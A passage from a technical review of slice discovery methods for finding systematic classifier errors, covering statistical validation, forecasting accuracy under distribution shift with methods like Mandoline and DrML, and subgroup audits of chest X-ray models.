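where $r$ is the share of the group that the slice contains, and $e_{\text{in}}$ and $e_{\text{out}}$ are the error rates on group members inside and outside the slice. The user sees only $e_{\text{in}}$. For the zebras, $r$ is 0.1, $e_{\text{in}}$ is 100% and $e_{\text{out}}$ is zero, which gives 10%. If the slice had contained 80 of the 100 images, all wrong, the group's error rate would be at least 80% whatever happened on the other 20. A slice that covers little of its group therefore says little about the group.

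Running the method on new images doesn't always solve this. Domino's mixture model uses the classifier's predictions to decide which images belong to a slice, so on new data it will again favour images the classifier gets wrong. A rule that uses only the embedding avoids that problem, but it may still pick out the hardest part of the group the user has in mind. To test the user's conclusion, someone has to find new images that fit the description, without looking at the predictions, and count the errors. Among 40 new photographs of zebras with people, the classifier would get about four wrong.

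### The worst of fifty clusters

Chance can also make a group look weak. Suppose a program divides 2,000 test images into 50 clusters of 40 without using the model's errors, and the model's true error rate is 10% in every cluster. No cluster is weak, but the number of errors $X$ in each one varies according to the binomial distribution:

$$P(X=x)=\binom{40}{x}\,0.1^{x}\,0.9^{40-x}.$$

A cluster has 4 errors on average and only a 1.55% chance of having 9 or more. But the program returns the worst of 50 clusters, and the chance that at least one has 9 or more is $1-(1-0.0155)^{50}$, or 54%.

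| Errors in a cluster | Observed error rate | Chance for one cluster | Chance for at least one of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or more | 20% or more | 4.2% | 88% |
| 9 or more | 22.5% or more | 1.5% | 54% |
| 10 or more | 25% or more | 0.5% | 22% |
| 12 or more | 30% or more | 0.04% | 2% |

The worst cluster will therefore typically show about 9 errors, or 22.5%, more than twice the true rate. A fresh sample of 40 images from the same cluster would contain about 4 errors, because the excess in the first sample was due to chance. Since the second test covers only one cluster, 8 errors in the fresh sample would be enough for significance at the usual 5% level.

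A user without new images can apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of clusters. A cluster then needs 12 errors to count as weak. The correction works only if the program formed the clusters without using the errors. Domino and PlaneSpot use the model's predictions to form groups, so they effectively choose among far more than 50 candidates.

The usual remedy is to split the data, searching for groups in one part and testing them in the other. This leaves less data for the test. If a cluster's true error rate is 25%, a test at the 5% level will detect the weakness 82% of the time with 40 fresh images, but only 59% of the time with 20. *Adaptive discovery of effect modification in matched observational studies* (2026) likewise describes data splitting as free of assumptions but liable to miss real subgroups.

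### Tests with statistical guarantees

In *SubROC*, Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues (2025) searched tabular data for subgroups on which a classifier had an unusually low AUC. The subgroups were defined by combinations of recorded attributes, such as sex and marital status. They divided each dataset into four equal parts, one each for training the classifier, searching for subgroups, testing their significance and evaluating the results. The test compares a subgroup's AUC with the AUCs of 1,000 random subsets of the same size and class balance, then corrects for the number of subgroups tested.

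In their main results, Siegl and colleagues used a plain search for low AUC to find the five worst subgroups in each of five datasets. Only one of these 25 subgroups passed the test. In the largest dataset, taken from a census, the five subgroups had AUCs on average 0.95 below the overall figure, close to the largest gap possible. They averaged only 25 people each, just above the minimum size of 20. Some of the 24 subgroups that failed may still be real weaknesses, since a test on so few people can easily miss one. When the researchers changed the search to favour larger and more balanced subgroups, 99 of the top 100 in the census data passed. In the smallest dataset, with 690 rows, none of the 41 subgroups passed.

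The same approach works with clusters. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) examines a system that flagged students for checks on their college grants. The researchers formed clusters on one part of the data, assigned the remaining students to the nearest cluster centre, and tested for differences only among those students, with a Bonferroni correction. In one cluster the system had marked 49% of students as high risk, compared with 14% of everyone else. In simulations where the clusters did not really differ, splitting the data and applying the correction together prevented false findings. The audit compared how often the system flagged students, but the procedure would be the same for error rates.

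Some newer methods are designed to waste less data. Wang, Lin and Zhao (2024), in *False Discovery Rate Control via Data Splitting for Testing-after-Clustering*, cluster and test each half of the data separately and combine the results. Their method controls the expected share of false findings, but it tests which features differ between clusters, and the proof assumes Gaussian data and a large sample.

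*Chiseling* (2025) starts with the whole population and repeatedly shrinks it to a smaller region, choosing what to remove using only the data it has already removed. The examples still inside the region have not influenced the choice, so they remain a random sample from it and can be used for a valid test. The user sets a limit on the overall chance of a false alarm, and the algorithm divides it among the tests. The starting population could be a region of an embedding, and the quantity tested could be the model's error rate.

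These guarantees apply to the rule that defines a subgroup. In tabular data, the rule is also the description, such as "married women". In images, someone has to describe a region of an embedding in words, and the description may fit a different set of images from the one in that region.

### What people conclude from slices

Johnson and colleagues studied this step in 2023. They trained a model to detect everyday objects in COCO photographs, without planting any weaknesses, and ran Domino and PlaneSpot on five kinds of object: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. As a baseline, they grouped randomly chosen mistakes into slices. They took four slices per object from each of the three methods, which gave 60 slices in total.

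The 15 participants were computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning. Each saw 12 slices, without knowing which method had produced them, and three participants saw each slice. For each slice, they looked at the 20 most typical images, with the model's mistakes outlined in red. They then described a single group on which they thought the model did badly and marked the images that belonged to it.

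This produced 180 hypotheses. To test each one, the researchers used CLIP to rank other photographs of the same object by how well they fitted the description, then kept up to 40 that actually matched it. They found at least 15 matching photographs for 136 of the hypotheses. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on these photographs was at least 20 points lower than on the 100 photographs closest to a plain caption such as "a photo of broccoli".

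By this standard, 73% of the hypotheses from Domino's slices were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random mistakes. Only the difference between Domino and random mistakes was statistically significant. That result may be less certain than it looks, because the test treated the hypotheses as independent, although three came from each slice and 12 from each participant.

Participants found the slices from Domino and PlaneSpot easier to describe than random mistakes. Their descriptions fitted about 13 of the 20 images, compared with 9 for the baseline. But descriptions that fitted more images were no more likely to be correct. For Domino and PlaneSpot, the rank correlation between the number of fitting images and the size of the accuracy gap was 0.08. Of the descriptions that fitted at least 15 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions from these methods.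 With fewer than 90 descriptions, a modest correlation of up to about 0.3 remains possible, but a strong one is unlikely.

Johnson and colleagues suggest that the methods pick out the misclassified members of a group even when the model does well on the rest. The participants also disagreed about what they saw. All three readers gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the slices from Domino and PlaneSpot, including one where all three wrote that the model failed on broccoli on pizza. For 30% of slices, they gave three different descriptions.

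The percentages of correct hypotheses depend heavily on how the researchers chose the images for the check. CLIP tends to prefer clear, typical views. The model detected broccoli in 88% of the 100 images closest to the plain caption, but in only 58% of all broccoli images. The researchers therefore tried two other comparisons:

| Comparison | Domino | PlaneSpot | Random mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
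| Images that fit the description, against 100 typical images of the object | 73% | 49% | 35% |
| The same images, against all images of the object | 53% | 41% | 20% |
| Images that fit the description much better than the plain caption, against all images of the object | 89% | 67% | 48% |

The order of the methods stayed the same, and Domino beat random mistakes significantly each time. But estimates of how often a team can trust a Domino slice ranged from 53% to 89%. The images came from the test set that the algorithms had searched, so the mistakes that inspired a hypothesis could also help confirm it. An independent set of images would be a stricter test.

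### A coherence score that needs no labels

The number of fitting images is a rough measure of coherence and depends on who is looking. Yu and colleagues proposed a measure that needs neither readers nor group labels. It uses the same links between neighbouring images as their search method, MCSD. The manifold compactness of a slice $S$ is

$$\text{MC}(S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i,j\in S} q_{ij},$$

where $q_{ij}$ is 1 if image $j$ is one of image $i$'s ten nearest neighbours in CLIP's embedding and 0 otherwise. In words, it is the average number of an image's ten nearest neighbours that are also in the slice. A score of 8 means that eight of the ten typically are. Larger slices tend to score higher simply because they contain more images, so the team compares slices of equal size.

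A manifold is a lower-dimensional, possibly curved surface near which the data lie. Links between neighbouring points follow this surface, whereas a straight line can cut across empty space. To check that this matters, the team compared broad and narrow groups of faces in CelebA. A narrow group should be more coherent than the broad group that contains it, and its compactness was always higher. Variance, which measures spread in straight-line distance, sometimes put the groups in the wrong order. For example, it was higher for blond men (39.6) than for all blond people (36.2).

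They also tested the score on 886 classifiers from Domino's benchmark. MCSD had the highest precision-at-10 for every cause of weakness, with 61% against Domino's 53% for rare groups, 61% against 52% for noisy labels, and 47% against 36% for spurious cues. Ranking the four methods by compactness gave the same order as ranking them by precision, except that Spotlight overtook Domino on spurious cues. This is limited support for the score, because only four methods were compared and one of them, MCSD, was designed to maximise compactness.

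Compactness can't solve the problem Johnson and colleagues found, because its formula doesn't include the model's errors. A set of nearly identical photographs that the model classifies perfectly would score very well. In a test on chest X-rays of ill patients, PlaneSpot's slice had the second-highest compactness of four methods (3.66), but the model's accuracy on it was 42.8%, only slightly below the overall 45.5%. Domino's slice was much less compact (1.53), but the model's accuracy on it was much lower, at 31.5%.

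MCSD does better than the score alone because it searches for high loss and compactness together. It also avoids some of the problems with chance. After finding a slice in validation data, MCSD trains a small classifier to recognise the slice's members from their embeddings, then uses it to pick out members among separate test images, so errors on the test images play no part in choosing them. The low accuracy on MCSD's slice of blond CelebA faces was measured on test images chosen this way.

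A moderate preference for compact slices may even help the search find weaknesses that carry over to new images. When the team searched the blond faces for high loss alone, the model was 27.8% accurate on the resulting test slice. Adding a small weight on compactness led to a weaker region, where accuracy was 18.1%. One plausible reason is that isolated mistakes, such as those caused by wrong labels, are less likely to recur than mistakes shared by many neighbours. With the largest weight they tried, accuracy rose to 45.1% because the search favoured compactness too heavily over high loss. These figures come from a single class in one dataset.

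The remaining question is whether the slice represents the whole group that a reader would name. MCSD's slice of blond faces seems to. It appeared to consist of men, and the model's accuracy on it was 33.8%, close to the 37.8% on the worst labelled group, which is usually blond men in this task. For the ill patients, the sampled X-rays were all frontal views, but Yu and colleagues don't report the model's accuracy on all frontal X-rays of ill patients, so the slice could be an unusually difficult part of that group. They also named the image themes themselves, so it is unclear whether independent readers would agree more often about compact slices than they did in the 2023 study.

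### Checking machine-written descriptions

Writing descriptions before looking for high-error images avoids much of this problem. In GH-ESD, Zhang and colleagues use a vision-language model to score how well each proposed description fits every object, including those the detector got right. If the detector gets ten of 100 zebras wrong, the method therefore can't report those ten alone as a group with 0% accuracy.

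Some of the surviving sentences could still be due to chance, because the method tests many sentences and Zhang and colleagues don't describe retesting the survivors on a second set of images. They did apply one sentence, "bicycle partially occluded by a person", to COCO's training images and used it to retrain a detector. They report that the detector improved on bicycles in general, but this doesn't show how often the original detector failed on partly hidden ones.

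The image-reading model can also put the wrong images in a group. Gannamaneni and colleagues studied this problem with CLIP, which they used to label attributes from a list that safety experts might choose, such as hats or eyeglasses. If only a share $p$ of the images in a slice really have the attribute, the slice's error rate is

$$e_{\text{slice}}=p\,e_{\text{in}}+(1-p)\,e_{\text{wrong}},$$

where $e_{\text{wrong}}$ is the error rate on images that don't belong. Suppose the model fails on 50% of people in hats and 5% of everyone else. If only 60% of the people CLIP labels as wearing hats really are, the slice's error rate is 32%. Returning only mistakes exaggerates a weakness, but mislabelled members can hide one.

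To estimate the true rate, they check by hand 60 images per attribute value. If $p'$ is the share of images outside the slice that really lack the attribute, and $e_{\text{rest}}$ is the error rate outside the slice, the corrected estimate is

$$e_{\text{group}}=\frac{p'\,e_{\text{slice}}-(1-p)\,e_{\text{rest}}}{p+p'-1}.$$

In the hat example, if $p'$ is 99%, the error rate outside the slice is 5.45% and the formula recovers the true 50%.

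They tested this on a large pretrained network that had to recognise a person in each of CelebA's 202,599 face images. People had already labelled these images, so the team could measure the true error rate on each whole group. The network often failed on people in hats. For women in hats, the true error rate was 69%, while CLIP's labels gave 38% and the corrected estimate was 61%. Across the seven slices ranked highest after correction, CLIP's labels always understated the error rate, by 16 points on average. The corrected estimates were off by about 10 points on average and were usually too high.

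The correction also removed what had been the top slice, people with hats and pale skin, which was unreliable because CLIP is poor at recognising pale skin. On the same data, Domino's top slice contained 64% of all the network's mistakes, so a single description is unlikely to explain them.

The correction assumes that the network fails equally often on group members that CLIP labels correctly and on those it misses. Gannamaneni and colleagues found that this isn't always true. A dark or blurred photograph, for example, could mislead both CLIP and the model under test.

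## Which distribution shifts a slice can predict

Checking a slice on fresh examples shows how often the model currently fails on that group. Teams usually also want to know how often it will fail when they run it next year or in another country, on data that nobody has labelled yet. Whether an old slice helps predict this depends on what has changed.

### What a slice adds to a forecast

Suppose a set of slices covers the old data, with each image in exactly one slice. Let $e_s$ be the model's error rate on slice $s$ in the old data, $e'_s$ its error rate on that slice in the new data, and $q_s$ the slice's share of the new data. Some new images may belong to a group that the old data didn't contain. If their share is $q_0$ and the model's error rate on them is $e'_0$, the overall error rate in the new data is

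$$\text{new error} = \sum_s q_s\, e'_s + q_0\, e'_0.$$

A slice found beforehand supplies only the old error rate $e_s$. The forecast is therefore $\sum_s q_s e_s$, and it misses the true figure by

$$\sum_s q_s\,(e'_s - e_s) + q_0\, e'_0.$$

With two slices and no new group, the calculation looks like this:

| Situation | First slice | Second slice | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old data | 95% of images, 5% error | 5% of images, 40% error | 6.75% |
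| Shares change | 60% of images, 5% error | 40% of images, 40% error | 19% |
| Shares change and the first slice gets harder | 60% of images, 15% error | 40% of images, 40% error | 25% |

The slices can predict the rise from 6.75% to 19% if the new shares are known. Nothing in the old data could have revealed the last 6 points, which come from a 10-point increase on 60% of the images.

A correct forecast of the overall error doesn't prove that each slice's error rate has stayed the same. If the first slice's error rose to 15% while the second's fell to 25%, the overall error would be exactly the predicted 19%.

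The error rate inside a slice can change for two reasons, which Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, separate with a formula. For a subgroup $A$, with 0 marking the old data and 1 the new, the change in average loss is

$$E_1[\ell \mid A]-E_0[\ell \mid A] = \big(E_1[Z_0\mid A]-E_0[Z_0\mid A]\big) + E_1[Z_1-Z_0\mid A],$$

where $Z_0(x)$ and $Z_1(x)$ are the average losses on input $x$ in the old and new data. The term in brackets measures the effect of having different inputs in the subgroup. The last term measures the effect of the same inputs getting different labels, for instance because curators have reclassified a species.

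Finer slices can make some of the first effect predictable. Suppose the first slice in the table mixes daylight photographs, with 2% error, and night photographs, with 22%. If night photographs make up 15% of the slice, its error rate is 5%. If their share rises to 65%, the error rate rises to 15%. A team with separate slices for day and night could have predicted all 25%. But each further division leaves fewer images per slice, which makes the old error rates less certain.

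Such a split also needs old and new inputs to overlap, because $Z_0$ can't be measured on inputs that never occurred before. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) assumes this overlap and notes that images and text need more work, although its method could already run on a small embedding or on named concepts. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) separates three sources of loss, which are rare and unseen examples, a larger share of hard but familiar examples, and a changed relationship between features and outcomes.

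### Sorting the shifts

For slices, it is most useful to sort shifts by the part of the calculation they change:

| What changes | Waterbirds example | Effect on the calculation | Can old slices predict it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportions of the groups | More waterbirds on land | $q_s$ | Yes, once someone has measured the new shares |
| Appearance within a group | A new camera blurs the birds | $e'_s$ | Only if the old data contain similar images in a slice of their own |
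| The groups themselves | Birds in flight against the sky | $q_0$ and $e'_0$ | No |
| Link between cue and label | Water no longer suggests a waterbird | $q_s$ or $e'_s$, depending on the slices | Only if the slices separate birds by both type and background |

Yu and colleagues call slice discovery equivalent to evaluating a model under subpopulation shift, a change in the groups' proportions. Slices work best for this kind of shift.

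A change in the link between cue and label is harder to predict. Suppose a model misclassifies 5% of waterbirds on water and 40% of landbirds on water. If 90% of the birds on water are waterbirds, the error rate for all birds on water is 8.5%. If only half are, it rises to 22.5%. A team with a separate slice for each type of bird could predict this rise from the change in proportions, but a team with a single slice for water backgrounds would see that slice's error rate nearly triple for no visible reason.

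The finer slices are harder to count in new data, though. To count the landbirds on water in unlabelled photographs, somebody must know which birds are landbirds, which is the label the model is supposed to predict. The slicing functions that Eyuboglu and colleagues define have the same problem, because they take the true label as an input.

### Mandoline: reweighting the old data

Slices that depend only on the input don't have this problem. A program can count their members in the new data without labels, which gives the missing shares $q_s$. *Mandoline* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2021) bases its method on this idea and on the way pollsters adjust a sample to match the population.

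The method takes a labelled set of old examples, an unlabelled set of new ones, and some slicing functions, which are usually simple rules that a user writes. It weights the old examples so that each slice has the same share as in the new data, then computes the model's accuracy on the weighted examples. In the two-slice example, each image in the first slice would get a weight of 60/95, or 0.63, and each image in the second a weight of 40/5, or 8. The weighted error rate, 19%, is the forecast.

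Large weights make the forecast less certain. With 1,000 old images, only 50 would belong to the second slice, and each would count eight times. The 95% margin of error would be about 5.5 points, compared with about 1.5 points for the unweighted figure.

Real slices overlap. Ten of them can combine in 1,024 ways, and many combinations may have no old examples at all. Mandoline therefore doesn't estimate a weight for each combination separately. It describes each example by a list $\phi(x)$ of the slices it belongs to, with selected pairs of slices as extra entries, and makes the weight proportional to $e^{\delta\cdot\phi(x)}$. It chooses $\delta$ to maximise

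$$\text{average}_{\text{new}}\big[\delta\cdot\phi(x)\big] - \log\,\text{average}_{\text{old}}\big[e^{\delta\cdot\phi(x)}\big].$$

At the maximum, each slice and each selected pair of slices makes up the same share of the weighted old data as of the new data. If a slicing rule is unreliable, the user can specify how often it is right, and the method corrects for its errors.

Importance weighting, a more familiar approach, compares the old and new inputs directly. It works poorly on inputs as complex as images and can fail because of irrelevant details. If every new photograph had a timestamp that no old one had, no old photograph would count as similar to the new data. Such details don't affect Mandoline unless a slice is based on them.

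The method assumes that the same input would get the same label in both datasets and that every slice value in the new data also appears in the old. Chen and colleagues prove an upper limit on its error with three parts: one for relevant changes that the slices don't capture, one for unreliable slices that the user fails to correct, and one for chance, which is the only part that more data reduces.

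They tested Mandoline on several changes in the data. The last two columns show how far, on average, each estimate of accuracy was from the truth:

| Change in the data | Slices | Old accuracy, unadjusted | Mandoline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurry faces in CelebA rise from 1% to 30% | The recorded blur label | 1.74 points | 0.16 points |
| A different mix of identity groups in online comments | Eight recorded identity labels | 1.62 points | 0.12 points |
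| Sentence pairs from one genre, then from many | The model's prediction and its uncertainty | 6.2 points | 3.6 points |

The researchers created the shifts in the first two results by changing the proportions of recorded groups, so these results show that the method works when its assumptions hold. Replacing the identity labels with keyword rules, such as looking for "man" or "male", did no harm (0.10 points).

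The third test is more demanding because it uses two separately built datasets, SNLI and MNLI. The task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Across eight models, Mandoline's worst estimate was 5.9 points off, compared with 15.6 points for the worst unadjusted figure.

In a harder version of this task, the link between a cue and the label changes in a way that a single slice misses. Some sentence pairs have a second sentence that uses only words from the first. In SNLI, the second sentence follows from the first in all but 1.7% of these pairs. Another dataset, HANS, consists entirely of such pairs, and in half of them the second sentence doesn't follow. Chen and colleagues moved 1% of HANS into the old data and used the rest as the new data. With a single slice for shared words, Mandoline's estimate was off by 16.9 points. Rules for negation and word order reduced the error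 to 11.8 points, rules about sentence structure to 6.9, and the model's uncertainty to 5.9. Adding the output of a classifier trained to tell the two datasets apart reduced it to 0.6. They chose the new rules knowing how HANS differed from SNLI, which a team facing an unknown shift wouldn't know.

Slices based on a model's uncertainty can capture changes in appearance that slices based on content may miss. If a new camera blurs the birds, the share of waterbirds on land may stay the same, but the model's predictions may be uncertain for more images, and Mandoline can measure that change in proportions. When models trained on film reviews were tested on tweets, their accuracy dropped by as much as 23 points. Mandoline estimated their accuracy using only uncertainty slices, with an average error of 4.7 points. This works only if the model's error rate at each level of uncertainty stays about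 the same, so it would fail if the model became confidently wrong. Uncertainty slices also don't show which kind of image is causing the errors.

### Testing a classifier with sentences

Mandoline can't weight a group that has no old examples. One alternative is to describe the missing group in words and test the model on the description. *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models Using Language* (Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues, 2023) does this with a method called DrML, for classifiers that take CLIP's image embeddings as input. Such a classifier can also take CLIP's embedding of a sentence, such as "a photo of a gull in the forest", and predict a label as it would for an image.

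This may seem unlikely to work, because CLIP's image and text embeddings lie in separate regions. But the team found that the gap between them is close to a constant vector $g$, perpendicular to the directions in which images differ from one another. They proved that if this holds exactly, a linear classifier $W$ trained on centred image embeddings with a suitable loss ignores the gap. For an image embedding $x$ and its caption's embedding $y$,

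$$x = y + g, \qquad Wg = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad Wx = Wy.$$

Image and caption embeddings don't match perfectly. On photographs of everyday objects, a linear classifier's F1 score, averaged over object types, fell from 0.68 on images to 0.54 on captions. Subtracting the average image embedding from each image and the average caption embedding from each caption raised the caption score to 0.62.

DrML looks for weak groups by combining attributes from a list, such as 200 bird species with four places. It puts each combination into 80 sentence templates and averages the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. The groups with the lowest averages are the suspected weaknesses. Across groups, the rank correlation between these averages and performance on real images was 0.65 on Waterbirds, 0.56 on faces and 0.70 on simple coloured shapes.

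Only the shapes tested the method on groups missing from the training data, since the classifier had seen nothing but orange triangles and green squares. Some of the predictions were as follows:

| Group | Predicted accuracy from sentences | Accuracy on images |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 32.6% | 32.3% |
| Landbirds on water | 70.3% | 65.2% |
| Green triangles | 16.4% | 6.2% |
| Orange squares | 29.9% | 3.4% |
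| Pink triangles | 50.4% | 98.6% |
| Red triangles | 56.5% | 99.5% |

DrML correctly identified green triangles and orange squares as weak groups. Zhang and colleagues also count pink triangles as a correct identification, but by their own measurements the classifier was almost perfect on them. DrML's low prediction for red triangles was wrong too. The method was right about new combinations of familiar colours and shapes but wrong about colours the classifier had never seen. Four groups are too few to establish a pattern, but predictions about wholly unfamiliar attributes need checking on real images.

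The team also ran Domino on the same tasks and found that, on data from the training distribution, it could discover only slices already present in that data. The shape data contained only orange triangles and green squares, so Domino had no examples of the two weak combinations, orange squares and green triangles. On the faces, where 93% of the training images showed white people, it returned slices of the majority group. It did find the orange squares and green triangles when given data from a different distribution. The paper lists pink triangles as a miss, but the model had no weakness on that group. The team made these comparisons by inspecting example slices rather than by computing a discovery rate.

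DrML needs a list of attributes and a classifier built on CLIP, and its developers warn that texture or the orientation of an object may be difficult to put into words. Generating images avoids the need for a CLIP-based classifier. *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues, 2023) introduces PromptAttack, a method in which experts define the conditions in which a model should work. Combinations of these conditions become prompts for an image generator. PromptAttack then ranks the groups by the median probability the classifier gives to the intended class. Using the median limits the effect of a few badly generated images.

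Ten attributes with four values each combine into over a million groups. PromptAttack can test a much smaller selection in which every pair of values from different attributes appears at least once, but it may then miss a failure that occurs only when three values are combined. In one example, PromptAttack found descriptions of minivans that caused a classifier to mistake many of the generated pictures for snowploughs.

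The generated pictures have to show what the prompt describes. When Zhang and colleagues used pictures from a 2022 image generator instead of sentences, the prompt "red square" produced pictures of Moscow's Red Square. Even with 20 pictures per group, the rank correlation with real performance was lower than with sentences on all three datasets, though better generators should narrow that gap.

### Guessing new slices with HiBug2

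*HiBug2* starts from combinations of tags, such as "white" and "sitting" for a teddy bear, and proposes further combinations in two ways. In tag substitution, it takes a slice on which the model is known to do badly and replaces one tag with the most similar tag for the same attribute, as measured by CLIP's text embeddings. In the instruction-based method, a language model receives the attributes and tags, but no information about the model under test, and suggests combinations likely to cause errors.

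The team tried both methods on three models. These distinguished five kinds of bear, located the joints of human bodies, and detected cars and pedestrians. Performance on the proposed slices was lower than overall performance in every case:

| Task | Slices proposed | Average change, tag substitution | Average change, language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bears | 100 | −7.6% | −18.4% |
| Body joints | 20 | −34.5% | −27.2% |
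| Cars and pedestrians | 40 | −64.6% | −18.0% |

These averages don't show how many of the proposed slices were weak. An average drop of 27% over 20 slices could mean that performance dropped 27% on all 20, or that it dropped 54% on half of them and not at all on the rest. Elsewhere in the paper, a slice counts as weak if performance on it is at least 0.2 lower than overall. The bear classifier's average drops are smaller than that, so at least some of the proposed bear slices were not weak by that standard.

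The researchers also don't specify which images they used to score the proposals. If the images came from the same collections, the test shows that the methods can extend a small validation set, which is the use the researchers suggest. It wouldn't show that the methods can anticipate a new camera or country.

A language model given no information about a particular classifier can suggest only weaknesses that many models share. How many weaknesses models share seems to depend on the task. The worst tenth of slices for each model overlapped by an average of 86% among four object detectors but only 31% among three bear classifiers. But the language model's suggestions did better than tag substitution on bears and much worse on cars and pedestrians, the opposite of what the overlap would suggest.

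### FailSAE and altered images

*FailSAE* instead predicts separately for each new image whether CLIP or a similar model will misclassify it. It sorts each image into one of four categories: a correct prediction, an error on an ordinary image, an error on an out-of-distribution image, or an error caused by an attacker. If these predictions stayed accurate on new data, they could help estimate $e'_s$, the new error rate that old slices can't supply.

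The method passes CLIP's internal embeddings through a sparse autoencoder with 49,152 features, averages each feature over the image, and keeps the 300 most active. A small network then predicts the category. The team trains the autoencoder first, then the network, then both together to make the features more useful for predicting errors.

With one version of CLIP, FailSAE chose the right category for 73.0% of ImageNet test pictures and 88.0% of CIFAR-10 pictures. On the simpler task of detecting wrong predictions, its AUC was 0.814 for ImageNet and 0.939 for CIFAR-10. It did better than the four earlier methods in the comparison.

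The "out-of-distribution" errors come from four kinds of artificial damage: speckle noise, blur, spatter and stronger colours. The team built the test set in a similar way from other images in the same collections. The results therefore show that FailSAE can recognise the kinds of damage it was trained on when they appear in new images. The team reports no tests on kinds of damage left out of training, such as fog, or on photographs from a different source.

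The labels also make the categories easier to separate than you would expect from their names. If CLIP misclassifies a picture both before and after the team blurs it, the original counts as an ordinary error and the blurred copy as an out-of-distribution error, even though blur may not have caused the mistake. A program could label many of these errors correctly by detecting blur.

Of the 1,000 features most often active during correct predictions, 703 were specific to particular classes, compared with 586 for errors on ordinary images and 616 for errors on damaged ones. A drop in class-specific features could therefore serve as a general warning sign of errors. But the difference is an average over many images, and it doesn't identify a group of errors that share a cause.

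### Slices fixed before a natural shift

The most direct test would be to find slices in one dataset, keep the rules that define them unchanged, and measure their error rates in a second dataset that differs for natural reasons. Such studies seem scarce. Singh and colleagues say that existing methods for finding weak subgroups work within a single distribution.

The closest experiments do not directly test whether slices discovered on one distribution predict errors on another. Mandoline used fixed slices on natural shifts between text datasets, but people wrote the rules that defined them, and it scored the estimate of overall accuracy, in which errors on different slices can cancel out. DrML ran Domino on data from a new distribution, but searched for slices again there instead of reusing the old ones.

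A fair test would have to measure each slice twice before the shift, because the error rate at discovery is usually too high. For example, a slice might show 40% error when the method finds it, 25% on fresh images from the same source, and 30% in the new dataset. Someone comparing only the 40% and the 30% would conclude that the model had improved on that group, when its error had risen from 25% to 30%.

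If the rule for assigning images to slices uses the model's predictions, as Domino's does, a new camera could change both how often the model fails on a slice and which images belong to it. Even if the rule uses only the image, the new camera may change which images fall in the slice. Anyone comparing the slice's error rates across cameras would therefore first have to check that it still contains the same kind of image.

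## Evidence from medical imaging

Hospitals replace scanners, change how they take images and admit new kinds of patient, so the images a medical classifier receives usually soon differ from those its developers tested it on. Testing whether a slice still predicts errors after such a change requires images from a later period or another site. The main medical studies of slice discovery all scored their slices on data from the same source. Evidence about other sites comes mostly from studies that measured performance for recorded patient groups or for the classifier as a whole.

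### Discovered groups in X-rays and skin lesions

*Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) adapts Domino, which clusters images using embeddings from a separate model, the classifier's predictions and the true labels. The adapted version leaves the true labels out of the mixture model, so it can assign an image to a group before the diagnosis is confirmed. A hospital could then count how many new patients fall into each group, which the original Domino doesn't allow. The team fitted 15 groups on validation images, using CLIP embeddings, and scored them on separate test images from the same collection.

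They first tested the method on groups they had created. They trained a classifier to detect an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly) using CheXpert Plus, a collection of 223,228 chest X-rays from Stanford, and added two artificial marks to the images, a hospital tag in one corner and bright vertical lines. At the strongest setting, each mark appeared on 80% of the training X-rays with an enlarged heart and 20% of the others. In the test images, each mark appeared on half of the X-rays with an enlarged heart and half of those without. The method separated all four combinations of marks, and the classifier's accuracy on each group it found matched its accuracy on the corresponding combination. An analyst who knew about only one of the marks would have missed most of the gap in accuracy.

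The marks no longer predicted the disease in the test images, so this was also a small, artificial test under distribution shift. The rule for assigning images still worked, but the team didn't check whether error rates from before the shift predicted those after it. The rates could have differed widely. For example, if half the patients are ill and the model predicts disease for every X-ray with both marks, it would be right on 94% of these X-rays in the original data and on 50% once the marks are random.

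On unaltered X-rays, most discovered groups had an accuracy of around 90%, but some fell below 60%. Recorded attributes such as age and sex revealed no group that weak. The October 2026 extension, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, repeated the X-ray analysis with more measures. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients the model detects, and specificity is the share of the others it correctly clears. The table compares some discovered groups with some recorded ones, all on the same test images:

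| Group | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All test images | 87% | 47% | 94% | 0.86 |
| A5: positive predictions | 61% | 98% | 2% | 0.67 |
| A10: positive predictions, pacemakers | 76% | 77% | 76% | 0.87 |
| A0: men with a high body mass index | 89% | 10% | 95% | 0.77 |
| A7: X-rays taken from back to front | 92% | 44% | 96% | 0.89 |
| Recorded: men | 88% | 48% | 94% | 0.86 |
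| Recorded: morbidly obese | 81% | 47% | 91% | 0.83 |
| Recorded: over 60 | 84% | 45% | 92% | 0.83 |

Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the discovered groups and from 80% to about 94% across the recorded ones. After correction for multiple comparisons, 11 of the 15 discovered groups and 8 of the 17 recorded groups differed significantly in accuracy from the rest of the data.

The model labelled almost every image in the weakest group, A5, as an enlarged heart, so the group's accuracy is nearly the same as the share of those positive predictions that were right. The overall figures imply that roughly 58% of all positive predictions in the test set were right, which explains A5's low accuracy. A team could therefore have found a group about as weak as A5 by selecting the positive predictions, without using an embedding.

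Bissoto and colleagues point out that the groups differ in sensitivity, specificity and AUC as well as accuracy, so differences in disease prevalence can't explain everything. But these measures also depend on how the groups are formed. If one group holds all the positive predictions and another all the negative ones, their sensitivities are 100% and 0%, whatever the images show. AUC also tends to be lower in a group of high-scoring images, because the healthy patients with low scores, who are easiest to rank, are in other groups. When the team replaced CLIP with BiomedCLIP, a version trained on biomedical images and text, the worst group again had an accuracy of 61% and an AUC of 0.67, as one would expect if the predictions, not the embedding, define this group.

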